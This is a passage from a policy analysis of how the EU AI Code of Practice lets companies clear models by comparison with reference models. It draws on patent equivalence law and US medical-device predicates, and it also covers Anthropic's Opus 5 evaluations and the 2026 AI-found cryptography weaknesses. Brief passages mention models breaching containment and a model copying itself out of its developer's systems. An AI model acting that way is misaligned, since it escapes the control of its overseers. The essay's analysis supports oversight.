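|---|---|
| Testing before release | Evaluation by independent outsiders for that risk |
| Monitoring after release | Free access for outside evaluators to the most capable versions, their written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards |
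| Updating the Model Report every six months | The update, if the model is similarly safe for every risk identified |
| Publishing summaries | The summary of the Model Report, and that of the company's framework if all its models are similarly safe |

The company still has to test the new model, decide whether its risks are acceptable and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison. The duties it can skip all help people outside the company check its work or stay informed about it. If the comparison is wrong, the AI Office may be the only outsider able to notice.

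A company that clears a model by comparison may also have to look at it again after an accident with the reference model. The Code treats the two as "similar models", and a near miss involving a similar model can be grounds for updating a Model Report.

If the reference model later stops qualifying, for instance because of new evidence of danger, the company has six months to find another one or carry out everything it skipped. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reported in November 2026 that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which their models breached containment. The answers could disqualify a reference model, and the company would then have to reconsider any model it had cleared against that one for loss of control.

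Six months is a long time at the current pace of model releases. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had a new leading model, Mythos 5, by June. But the company can't leave a model it knows to be dangerous on the market until the six months are over, because it may keep a model there only while the risks are acceptable.

### Models not worth stealing, and incidents reported together

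The Code's comparison for security is much looser. A company doesn't have to protect a model against theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. The downloadable model doesn't have to be safe, and the Code prescribes no benchmarks or safety margin for the comparison.

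If "inferior" refers to overall ability, the exemption could cover a dangerous model. In the earlier example, if model P's weights were public and model Q scored slightly lower overall, a company might leave Q unprotected even though criminals would want it for its greater skill at network attacks. The exemption makes sense only if the model is inferior in every ability that matters to a systemic risk. Even then, a stronger public model doesn't make it harmless for the new model to copy itself out of its developer's systems, which the security duties also cover.

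The Code's allowance for similar incidents is less risky because it affects only how companies report them. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. If it learns of a similar breach on day 3, it may include both in the report due on day 5, so the AI Office hears about the second breach three days before the deadline for reporting it separately. The Code doesn't define "similar" for incidents. A company could use the test for software flaws and ask whether one repair would have prevented both incidents. If not, the joint report should explain each cause separately.

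### Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic relied on this kind of comparison, although under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, when it released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. It judged that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5 in areas relevant to biological weapons, so it ran only automated tests, without expert red-teaming or trials with human participants.

| Test | Opus 5 compared with Mythos 5 |
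|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 0.59 against 0.56 |
| Designing RNA sequences and predicting how well they work | Similar or slightly better |
| The same task, with eight graded earlier attempts to learn from | Slightly worse on all measures but one |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will work | Equal or better in all five versions of the test |
| General capability index | 162.1 against 161.3 |

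These results alone don't suggest that Opus 5 is the weaker model. Anthropic's further evidence came from an experiment that gave a model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins by itself. The proteins had to bind to GDF-8, which regulates muscle, but not to the closely related GDF-11. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice, at different effort settings. In one run, it produced 17 unranked designs after giving up on telling the two targets apart. In the other, it produced none and went silent for the last eight hours. In both runs, it got stuck checking its own work.

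Three runs, one of Mythos 5 and two of Opus 5, are very little evidence. If the models were equally good and exactly one run succeeded, it would be the Mythos 5 run a third of the time. No other result from these three runs could have been stronger evidence of a difference. The comparison was also uneven, because this experiment used an early version of Opus 5, while Anthropic reported the best score from any version for the automated tests.

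The kind of weakness also matters, because if a model wastes hours checking its own work, a person supervising it can tell it to stop. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which would have such people. Anthropic did not run a trial with human participants, which could have shown how much they help and was the best way to check its reason for omitting the trial.

Anthropic may still be right, because Opus 5 also fell slightly behind Mythos 5 when both models could learn from earlier attempts, and open-ended research is closer to what CB-2 describes than short tests are. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't run the protein experiments at scale. But finding that a new model is "probably weaker" than the reference model gives only modest reassurance when the reference is close to the threshold, as Mythos 5 was.

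The safeguards also have to match. Anthropic limited general users to Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5, but gave Opus 5 the same level of biological protections as the older Opus 4.8. If Mythos 5 was acceptable partly because of its restrictions, an equally capable model without them isn't equally safe.

Opus 5 would have had some difficulty meeting the Code's conditions. If the virology test had 300 questions, for example, the 0.03 lead would be uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the true lead could be as large as 0.11. The two index scores, which Anthropic calls "statistically indistinguishable", could differ by anywhere from about −5 to +7 points if their published intervals are treated as independent. Seven points is about five months of progress at the rate that Anterola and colleagues treated as normal. The protein experiment couldn't offset a higher score, because a model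 has to meet all the conditions. At most, it could help Anthropic argue that the increase was minor and didn't materially raise the risk.

Opus 5 scored below Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, but whether it appears safer depends on the reference model. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, compared with 132 for Mythos 5 and only 2 for Opus 4.8. A company would therefore find Opus 5 safer than Mythos 5 but much more dangerous than Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that it allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Under the Code, Anthropic would have to explain why that exception doesn't materially raise the risk.

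### How small increases add up

Suppose a company clears each new model if it scores no more than 2 points above the one before, on the grounds that such a small difference can't matter. If the first model scores 50 and each of the next six uses the full allowance, the last scores 62, 12 points above the first, and the company has cleared every model without breaking its rule.

Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model with an ability of 50 would score 27% on a test with difficulty 60 and slope 0.1, and a model with an ability of 62 would score 55%. Between those two models, each two-point increase in ability adds only four or five percentage points to the score. Testers would need at least 1,500 attempts per model to detect a difference that small reliably.

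Patent courts avoid this problem because they compare each product with the claim, not with the last product that infringed it. A company can do something similar by comparing every new model with the last one it fully assessed. In the example, the second new model would be 4 points above the reference and would need a full assessment.

It is unclear whether the Code requires this. A model released since July 2025 can be a reference only if it has completed the full risk assessment, and a model cleared by comparison may not count as having done so. The rule on lost references suggests that it doesn't, because that rule requires the company to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment. But another provision requires companies to conduct the full assessment before they put any model on the market, with no exception for models cleared by comparison. On that reading,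 such a model has completed everything the Code required and can serve as the next reference.

The European Commission report on responsibility interprets its part of the Code using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, the purpose, and general principles of EU law such as proportionality. The same approach favours a ban on chains of comparisons here. In ordinary language, an assessment with parts left out isn't complete, and the Code's stated purpose is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The best argument against a ban is proportionality, since repeating a full assessment for every trivial variation would be wasteful. But a company could avoid that by comparing all the variations with the same fully assessed model. The AI Office could settle the matter with a sentence of guidance.

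Even if the Code allows chains, companies must define measurable levels of capability for each of the four named risks and judge every model against them. A model that had drifted past one of these levels should fail that check. But the check depends on good testing, and every model in the chain after the first could have gone without outside evaluation.

### The experience with medical devices

American regulators have allowed chains of comparisons for half a century. Under a law passed in 1976, a company can sell many kinds of medical device once it shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. A device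 cleared this way can then be the predicate for the next one. Devices sold before the law could serve as predicates without any earlier review, much like the AI models that came out before the Code. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court noted that the procedure focused on equivalence rather than safety.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the chain of comparisons behind the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, to 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the hip without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after a registry of British patients showed that about one in eight needed another operation within five years.

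One bad implant doesn't show that clearing devices by comparison is unsafe in general. In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen found that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009 involved devices cleared this way. But far more devices reach the market by comparison than through full approval, so the figure doesn't show that they fail more often. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) examined chains of comparison more directly and found that devices whose predicates had the most serious kind of recall were about six times as likely to have one themselves. Some of that difference may be because certain kinds of device are riskier than others.

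In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended replacing the procedure. The FDA disagreed, but said it was open to improving the procedure. In 2018 the agency reported that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old. It wanted companies to use newer predicates so that devices would keep up with better technology, though it didn't consider devices cleared against the older ones unsafe. In 2023 it proposed advising companies to avoid predicates with design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems.

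Preferring newer predicates makes sense when the worry is that old devices set too low a standard. With AI models, the worry is that each one is more dangerous than the last, so the newest model may be the worst reference unless it has had its own full assessment. The Code is stricter than US device law when a reference stops qualifying. A device that the FDA has removed from the market can't be a predicate for new ones, but devices already cleared against it don't automatically lose their clearance. Under the Code, an AI company that relied on a reference that no longer qualifies has six months to find another or complete the assessment.

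## How reliably patent tests of equivalence have worked

Medical device regulators can count recalls to see how well their comparisons have worked. Patent law has no such check, because no later event shows whether two products were equivalent. The closest substitute is a case in which different courts compare the same patent with the same product.

### One hair remover, two countries

The most famous such case concerns the Epilady, an electric device for plucking hair from the arms and legs. As Hatter (1995) describes in *The Doctrine of Equivalents in Patent Litigation*, a motor spins a curved steel spring against the skin. Hairs slip into the gaps that open between the coils on the outer side of the curve, and when the gaps close on the inner side, the coils grip the hairs and pull them out. Manufacturers made more than 5.8 million of these devices in two years. The patent's first claim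 required "a helical spring", according to *T 754/89*, a European Patent Office ruling on the patent's validity.

Remington then sold a rival device with a curved rod of synthetic rubber in place of the spring. Slits in the rubber opened and closed as the rod turned, plucking hairs in the same way. Improver, which owned the patent, sued in England and Germany.

| Stage | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|
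| First request for a temporary ban on sales | Refused, with no arguable case | Granted |
| Appeal | Granted | Ban lifted |
| Full decision | No infringement | Infringement |

Each appeal court took the other country's first ruling into account, so the two countries briefly swapped positions before returning to their original ones.

Courts in different European countries are supposed to read European patents in the same way. Under a protocol to the European Patent Convention, they must not treat a patent's claims as strictly literal limits or as mere guidelines. They have to find a position in between that gives the owner fair protection and other companies reasonable certainty.

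In England, Mr Justice Hoffmann used the three questions that the UK Supreme Court later revised in *Actavis*. Remington's expert pointed out several differences, including that the rubber rod gripped hairs with a third of the pressure and had a quarter as many slits. Hoffmann decided that none of them materially changed how the device worked. Both sides' experts agreed that a skilled reader would have found it obvious that such a rod would work the same way.

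Improver lost on the remaining question, whether readers would think the owner had meant to insist on a spring. Hoffmann thought readers might see good reasons for the owner to do so. Rubber loses energy as heat when it bends repeatedly, a rubber rod couldn't form the patent's preferred loop, and the patent office might have refused a claim broad enough to include rubber.

The Düsseldorf judges gave more weight to what the spring was for. They thought a skilled reader would see that the device needed an elastic part whose gaps opened and closed as it spun, and could work out from this that a slotted rubber rod would serve. The two courts agreed about how the devices worked but disagreed about how strictly the word "spring" limited the owner's claim. Ralston (2007), in *Foreign Equivalents of the U.S. Doctrine of Equivalents*, attributes such inconsistency partly to national tradition, since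 British courts had long read claims literally and German courts had read them broadly.

### One drug, several answers

Courts within one country can disagree too. Eli Lilly's patent claimed the disodium salt of pemetrexed, and Actavis planned to sell other forms of the drug. In 2014 the English trial judge found that this would not infringe the patent, directly or indirectly. A year later the Court of Appeal agreed that Actavis would not infringe directly, but held that it would infringe indirectly, because hospitals would dissolve the products in salt water and the sodium would produce the claimed form in solution. In 2017 the Supreme Court found direct infringement. In Germany, a Düsseldorf court found infringement, an appeal court reversed that ruling, and the Federal Court of Justice set the reversal aside and sent the case back to be reconsidered.

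The UK Supreme Court's new test removed one source of disagreement, whether a skilled reader could have predicted that the other forms would work. It kept the question about the owner's intention that had decided the Epilady case, but an owner no longer loses on that question merely because the claim's words can't cover the variant. Owners can still lose, and Solicitors Journal's *Salts Healthcare v Pelican Healthcare* reports that the Court of Appeal dismissed a claim over the internal welds of ostomy bags in February 2026. Mondaq describes the court's analysis of the intention question as part of its reasoning on equivalence.

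### How often owners win in the United States

*The (Unnoticed) Demise of the Doctrine of Equivalents* (Allison and Lemley, 2007) collected US rulings from three periods around the *Festo* decisions. *Works in progress* (Tushnet, 2006) contains notes on a talk Lemley gave about the draft. Patent owners succeeded on equivalence in 24% of more than 400 cases. In about two-thirds of those successes, the owner had only avoided losing before trial, and fewer than 10% of the cases ended in a final win. On other issues in patent cases, owners won more than half the time.

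The changes in the law made little difference to how often patent owners won. Owners won 14% of cases about estoppel before the Federal Circuit adopted its strict rule, 31% while the rule was in force and 33% after the Supreme Court relaxed it. The strict rule should have lowered the win rate, but the rate rose, though the differences were not statistically significant.

Allison and Lemley think the decline began earlier, after a 1996 Supreme Court decision confirmed that judges, not juries, interpret claims. Judges then did much of this interpretation before trial. A judge who had just ruled out literal infringement was unlikely to reopen the case by sending the question of equivalence to a jury. To test this explanation, Allison and Lemley added cases from 1993 to 1995 and found that the doctrine was still effective in those years.

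Petherbridge also found a decline in how often patent owners succeeded in Federal Circuit decisions from January 1992 to May 2007. Lim (2022), in *The (Unnoticed) Revitalization of the Doctrine of Equivalents*, notes that other researchers attributed the decline to *Festo* rather than to the change in how judges worked.

Lim's own sample of 351 decisions from 2009 to 2019 suggests a recovery. Owners won on the merits in 21% of district court cases and 22% of Federal Circuit cases, at least twice the earlier share of final wins. They won on procedure in 14% and 8%, respectively. Lim calls this a sharp fall from the two-thirds in the earlier study, but that figure was a share of owners' successes. As a share of all cases, it was about 16%, so the fall is much smaller than Lim's comparison implies in the Federal Circuit and slight in the district courts.

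It is also hard to say which cases succeed. In Lim's data, patent owners won on the merits 23% to 29% of the time against direct competitors and 15% to 18% of the time against others. But procedural stage was the only feature of a case that had a statistically significant link to the outcome.

None of these figures directly measures reliability. Suppose a fifth of all equivalence claims should win. A court that always decided correctly would have a win rate of 20%, and so would a court that upheld a fifth of them at random. To tell these courts apart, a researcher would need several courts to judge the same cases independently, which almost never happens.

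Appeals offer a partial substitute. Studies of the years after 1996 typically found that the Federal Circuit disagreed with the trial judge about the meaning of at least one claim term in roughly a third to two-fifths of the cases it reviewed. That is a lot of disagreement over a step that comes before equivalence. Lim (2020), in *Judging Equivalents*, found that the Federal Circuit upheld most district court decisions on equivalence, whichever side had won. This is mildly encouraging, but the Federal Circuit may only have been deferring to the lower courts. Lim also quotes Paul Michel, a former chief judge of the Federal Circuit, who called equivalence the "least predictable" doctrine in patent law to apply.

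### Why the answers vary

Hoffmann identified one cause in the Epilady case. Whether a substitute changes how an invention works "depends upon the level of generality" at which someone describes it. If the Epilady's function is to pull out hair, tweezers perform it too. If its function is to trap hair in gaps that open and close as a curved part spins, the rubber rod performs it but tweezers don't. If its function is to trap hair between the coils of a steel spring, only a steel spring performs it.

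All three descriptions are true, and the choice among them largely determines the answer. An online summary of the case, *Improver Corporation v Remington Consumer Products Ltd*, describes the underlying discovery as a curved rod with slits, which fits Remington's device better than Improver's.

Hoffmann's solution was to describe the invention as generally as the claim does. American courts instead require specific testimony from the patent owner. It must explain why the differences between the accused product and the claimed invention are insubstantial, or why the two perform substantially the same function in substantially the same way to get the same result. Critics find this too demanding. In a petition to the US Supreme Court, NexStep (2025) complained that the Federal Circuit had imposed a "rigid formula" for proving equivalence.

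The test itself is another cause. Like the US Supreme Court in *Warner-Jenkinson*, Allison and Lemley think function-way-result fits machines particularly well. People can see a spring grip a hair, but a chemical ingredient may do several things at once, and the test requires a single function and a single result. With pemetrexed, the part of the molecule that acts on the cancer was the same in every version. The sodium mainly affected whether the drug would dissolve, so lawyers could describe it as either essential or incidental.

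Mechanical inventions made up 62% of the equivalence cases in Lemley's talk and only 33% of patent cases overall, but the type of technology had no effect on who won. A test that fits a technology poorly may therefore make equivalence harder to explain without making patent owners less likely to prove it. The mix of cases has since changed. In Lim's sample, only 22% were mechanical, and more than half involved computers, communications, drugs or medical devices.

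Hindsight is harder to measure, but the tests make it likely. In the Epilady case, the question was whether the substitution would be obvious to a reader who had been told about both the spring and the rubber rod. Almost any substitute looks obvious to someone who has already seen it work. The revised question in *Actavis* increases the risk of hindsight, because the judge must always assess obviousness from the position of a reader who already knows that the variant works.

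The remaining cause is the conflict between fair protection for owners and certainty for competitors. The European protocol requires both but doesn't specify how to balance them, so the English and German judges could each claim to be following it. Judges seldom discuss the trade-off in terms of fairness. In a summary of Lim's earlier article, Oda reports that more than 70% of the cases never mentioned equity, the body of fairness principles from which the doctrine grew.

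### Europe's attempt at a single answer

The Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023, could prevent another split like Epilady, because one court can now decide infringement for many European countries at once. But Osborne Clarke's *UPC's Düsseldorf Local Division gives guidance on infringement by equivalents* (2026) reported on 22 July that the court's Court of Appeal had still not ruled on how to judge equivalence. Until it does, the local divisions that hear cases first don't have to follow each other.

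The division in The Hague was the first to set out a full test, in *Plant-e v Arkyne*. The owner has to win on four points:

1. The variant solves essentially the same problem as the invention and performs essentially the same function.
2. Covering it is proportionate to fair protection for the owner, given what the owner contributed and whether a skilled reader would find it obvious how to use the variant.
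3. A skilled reader would understand that the invention is broader than the literal claim, so that competitors have reasonable certainty.
4. The accused product is itself new and inventive compared with earlier technology.

The court in The Hague applied the test again in *Washtower v BEGA*. The patent required an L-shaped metal strip, and the defendant's cabinets had plastic ones. Boult Wade Tennant reports that the court issued a preliminary injunction because it thought infringement by equivalence was more likely than not.

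The Mannheim and Paris divisions objected that the Hague division had borrowed Dutch law without explaining why it should apply across Europe. In May 2026 the Düsseldorf division adopted the test anyway, in a case about locks for the swivelling wheels of a child's buggy. It found the patent valid but not infringed, according to Osborne Clarke's *Wonderland Nurserygoods Co., Ltd. v. Cybex GmbH & Ors*.

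The owner argued that both locks provided a stable connection between a part that turns and a part that doesn't, and that the arrangement of the pieces was technically irrelevant. The court refused to compare the locks so generally. It required the owner to explain what each substituted feature contributed to the invention's purpose. The rival design rearranged several parts at once, which the court considered a fundamental redesign. The court also saw no sign that a different test would have changed the outcome in that case.

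### In defence of the doctrine

Dropping the doctrine of equivalents could make patent law more predictable, but Pumfrey and Adelman argue in *The Doctrine of Equivalents in Various Patent Regimes* that patent protection is meaningless if trivial changes can defeat it. Most countries seem to agree. In an international survey described by Ralston, a majority of forty countries recognised some form of the doctrine, though few had used it in a case.

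Court records may also make the doctrine look worse than it is. Companies tend to settle when the answer is clear, so judges see an unusual number of hard cases. Patent owners also usually plead equivalence as a fallback. If an owner with a strong case wins on the literal words of the patent, the court may never consider equivalence, so more of the rulings on equivalence come from weaker cases.

One of these effects raises the win rate and the other lowers it. A well-known theory of litigation predicts that if both sides settle the obvious cases, patent owners should win about half of the rest. Lemley argued that this makes a rate of 24% more striking. But Lim pointed out that the theory applies to whole disputes, while a patent case contains many separate issues, and there is no reason to expect owners to win half of each.

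Much of the doctrine's effect may also occur outside court. At Lemley's talk, one questioner suggested that its vagueness helps the parties reach a compromise. A company considering replacing a metal part with a plastic one might drop the idea, or pay for a licence, because a court could rule against it. A count of judgments would not include that company. *A Penguin's Defense of the Doctrine of Equivalents* makes the related point that the doctrine's declining use and success in court are only a small part of the story.

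### Which problems would follow the tests into AI

No one has tested how consistently assessors would apply these tests to AI hazards, so the following is inferred from the patent record. The problem of generality would carry over almost unchanged. In the ransomware example, the software attack (A), the help-desk deception (B) and the faster locking of the data (C) are all the same if the function is "helps a criminal extort money". If the function is "gains administrator control", A and B match but C doesn't. If it is "exploits a flaw in software", A matches neither B nor C.

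Defining the stages of an attack in advance guards against this. The Düsseldorf division's rule would too, because it requires the assessor to explain what each ability contributes. The assessor could also repeat the comparison with a slightly broader description and a slightly narrower one. If the answer changes, the assessor should record that and treat the match as doubtful.

The function-way-result test would suit some AI hazards better than others. A cyberattack, like a machine, has steps with visible results, so two teams can check whether a model gained administrator control. Help with biological research is closer to the chemistry cases. A model might answer a thousand small questions for a team over several months, and nobody could say which answer performed which function. Assessors will therefore probably disagree more over CB-2 than over most cyber thresholds.

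Hindsight would cause a different kind of mistake. Once a test has shown that a model can use a new technique, assessors may feel they had expected it all along, decide that an earlier report already covers it, and end the review too soon. After a real attack, investigators might be tempted to conclude that some earlier finding was obviously the same hazard and that the company should have known. Having assessors write and date a note of what they expect before each test would limit both errors.

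The conflict between fairness and notice should be milder for AI hazards than for patents. A patent court has to rule that the defendant either infringed or didn't, while a company unsure whether two findings count as the same hazard can apply safeguards first and clarify its framework's wording later. The conflict would be as severe as in patent law if a regulator fined companies for findings that only resembled the ones their frameworks described.

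Differences in tradition would probably also affect how people compare AI findings. A security engineer and a biosecurity lawyer, or regulators in California and Brussels, may read the same threshold as differently as the English and German judges read "helical spring". The European protocol shows that a shared statement of principle isn't enough to prevent this. People also need a stock of decided examples and someone whose ruling the others will follow.

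Assessors could largely avoid the selection of hard cases. Courts hear only disputes that are brought and not settled, while a company can compare all of its findings, including the many easy ones. Its overall error rate could therefore be much lower than patent litigation would suggest. It can also deliberately repeat what happened by accident with the Epilady, giving the same pairs of findings to two teams that don't consult each other and counting how often they disagree.

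## Who decides, and how to compare findings that are secret

Two teams can judge the same pair of findings only if someone gives them access to both. Patent courts have rules for granting such access, even when the evidence includes trade secrets. An AI company usually controls how much of its findings outsiders can see. In late 2026, for example, two companies found weaknesses in cryptography and would share the details only with governments and a few others.

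### How a patent case divides the work

In *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996), the patent covered a system for tracking clothes at a dry cleaner's, and its claim referred to "inventory". Westview's system recorded invoices but couldn't track individual garments. A jury found infringement after hearing an expert explain the claim. The trial judge overturned the verdict because he read "inventory" as including the clothes themselves. The US Supreme Court unanimously agreed that the meaning was for the judge to decide, because judges have more practice at interpreting documents and are more likely to read a patent the same way across cases.

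A jury then compares the product with the claim, or the judge does if there is no jury. Experts testify about how a skilled person would see any substitute. The patent owner must show that infringement is more likely than not. In *Medtronic v. Mirowski* (2014), the Supreme Court left that burden on the owner even though a licensee had started the case, partly because the owner is better placed to explain how a product infringes the patent. A competitor who argues that the patent is invalid must meet a higher standard, clear and convincing evidence.

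Both sides see the evidence. If it is confidential, the judge can issue a protective order that lets a rival's outside lawyers and experts read it but forbids them from sharing it with the rival's engineers. The losing side can appeal.

A company that applies its own threshold usually does most of this work itself. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level while preparing to sell shares to the public, so a company can reach a cautious answer when it has money at stake. But outsiders knew that Astra had crossed the threshold because OpenAI announced it. They are much less likely to hear about a finding that a company placed below the threshold.

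### The cryptography findings

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve. A large quantum computer could solve some of the problems behind today's encryption, so the US standards agency, NIST, has issued "post-quantum" standards to replace it. Several of these standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November, the company released four papers on lattices, based on work by an internal version of Claude. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattice problem behind the new standards, and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems,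 according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an outside panel of cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The panel found that the new attack would need vastly more computation against NIST's standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The attack matters because it suggests that enlarging these systems in a certain way would add less security than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects others to improve the attack, but doesn't know whether that will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. A day later, Ryan (2026) also concluded in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography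 results* that the attack doesn't break lattice-based cryptography.

On 2 December, US officials announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its press release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), described the discoveries and quantum computing together as a "significant threat". These messages don't conflict, because a threat can be significant without being immediate. The officials didn't name the affected algorithms, and it wasn't clear whether they were referring to Anthropic's papers.

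The next day NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the announcement seems to refer to the published lattice work, not the private disclosures.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was clearer about which findings it meant. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms that are currently in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers. He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

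On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the US government. The companies described these weaknesses as unrelated to the lattice papers and no threat to NIST's post-quantum standards. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statement as part of an effort to end the confusion of the previous few days.

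People who merged the two sets of findings that week might have assumed that the panel's reassurance about lattices also covered the secret weaknesses. Or they might have taken the NSA's urgency to mean that the new standards had failed, and so put off the move the agency was urging.

### What an outsider can check about "separate"

The safeguard test strongly supports the claim that these are different hazards, provided the two companies have described the secret findings accurately. They say the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the secret weaknesses. If so, switching to those standards protects against the secret weaknesses but not against the lattice attack, which targets the mathematics behind the standards.

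An outsider can also look at what informed organisations did. The NSA left the lattice-based standards in its guidance. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They would be unlikely to speed up a move to standards they knew were failing.

The number of official statements is less convincing, because the British, American and company statements may all depend on the same disclosures. The companies told the NSA about the discovery, and the NSA told its British partner, Whitehouse's agency, through classified channels. Whitehouse called the discovery "valid", but the public doesn't know whether British experts checked it themselves.

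The companies' phrase "separately found" means that the researchers worked independently, but the companies also haven't disclosed whether the researchers found the same weakness. If they did, the two findings are one flaw, like the duplicate crashes that a single repair stopped, and a third team might well find it too. If the weaknesses are different, more of today's encryption could be at risk.

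Outsiders have tried to infer what hasn't been disclosed. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers from the NSA's wording that some widely used elliptic-curve cryptography is probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Matishak and Martin give a reason to doubt this. The guidance tells operators to remove several methods without describing them as broken, and none of those methods was approved for national security systems anyway. Soghoian collects other clues, including advice from the head of Cloudflare, an internet company that was briefed, to assume that both elliptic curves and the older RSA method are affected. That advice could reflect inside knowledge or just caution.

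CIRG's own use of "separate" is much easier to check. The panel notes that Anthropic's result is separate from some recent attacks on structured lattices that build on work by OpenAI. It gives enough detail for readers to see why: Anthropic's attack needs a quantum computer and the others don't.

Defenders may have to consider the hazards together even if they are separate. The panel encourages hybrid systems, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that one can still protect the data if the other fails. If an organisation pairs a lattice scheme with an older method that the secret findings weaken, it gets less protection than it expects. To choose the second method well, it needs to know which methods the findings weaken.

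### What a trusted comparer would need to see

A comparer may be able to confirm that an attack works without learning how. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is very easy to verify, because anyone with the code can check that it recovers the keys. If the attack is secret, the comparer could instead give the company a new test case and check the answer. This doesn't work for an attack that only makes an impractical calculation somewhat faster. A computer-checked proof helps in that case, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

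Deciding whether two attacks are the same hazard takes more information:

- which algorithms and key sizes each attack affects
- enough of the method to judge whether one repair would stop both
- the cost and equipment, including whether the attacker needs a quantum computer
- how much the model did and how much human experts added
- what the companies tried without success.

CIRG has asked AI companies to share the last of these, along with how much effort they devoted to each system. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a system resisted attack or was never seriously attacked.

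Whoever compares the findings should also have no stake in the answer. The NSA has the expertise, but it breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may benefit from keeping a weakness secret. An outside panel avoids that conflict. Several of CIRG's members had two weeks with the lattice results before publication, which shows that advance review is practical. But rumours spread during those two weeks, including false ones that RSA had been broken. Whatever the source of those rumours, a panel handling a more dangerous finding would need tighter rules, which could be modelled on a protective order.

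A company can also make a secret finding easier to check later by writing a dated description and publishing a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. When the company released the description, outsiders could confirm that it hadn't been rewritten to suit later events, though the fingerprint wouldn't show that the description was true.

Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order a patent applicant not to disclose an invention if publication would harm national security. In ordinary times the order expires after a year unless an agency renews it, and the applicant can appeal and seek compensation.

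That procedure doesn't cover findings that nobody tries to patent. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, describes NSA proposals to require security clearances for sensitive work and to let the agency see significant findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

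OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended the government's right to decide who sees such research. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same work: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Both could be right, since a government may have good reason to restrict who sees a particular attack but be unable to stop others from finding it. Secrecy should therefore have an end date, especially if it also holds back defenders.

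### Channels between companies

Companies already have some ways to share findings. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the two companies tested each other's public models that summer to look for problems the developer's own tests had missed. The cryptography findings, however, came from unreleased models, which rivals normally cannot test.

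In the cryptography case, information also passed from the companies to the US government, and from there to Britain. It is unclear from the joint statement whether either company saw the other's methods. Each could have agreed to the text after comparing its own finding with the lattice papers. To find out whether they had discovered the same weakness, the companies could start by exchanging only the names of the affected algorithms through a neutral expert. If the names didn't overlap, the expert would still need to check whether the attacks relied on the same mathematical idea.

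### The restrictions of June 2026

Governments can also treat findings differently without explaining why. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the president's executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

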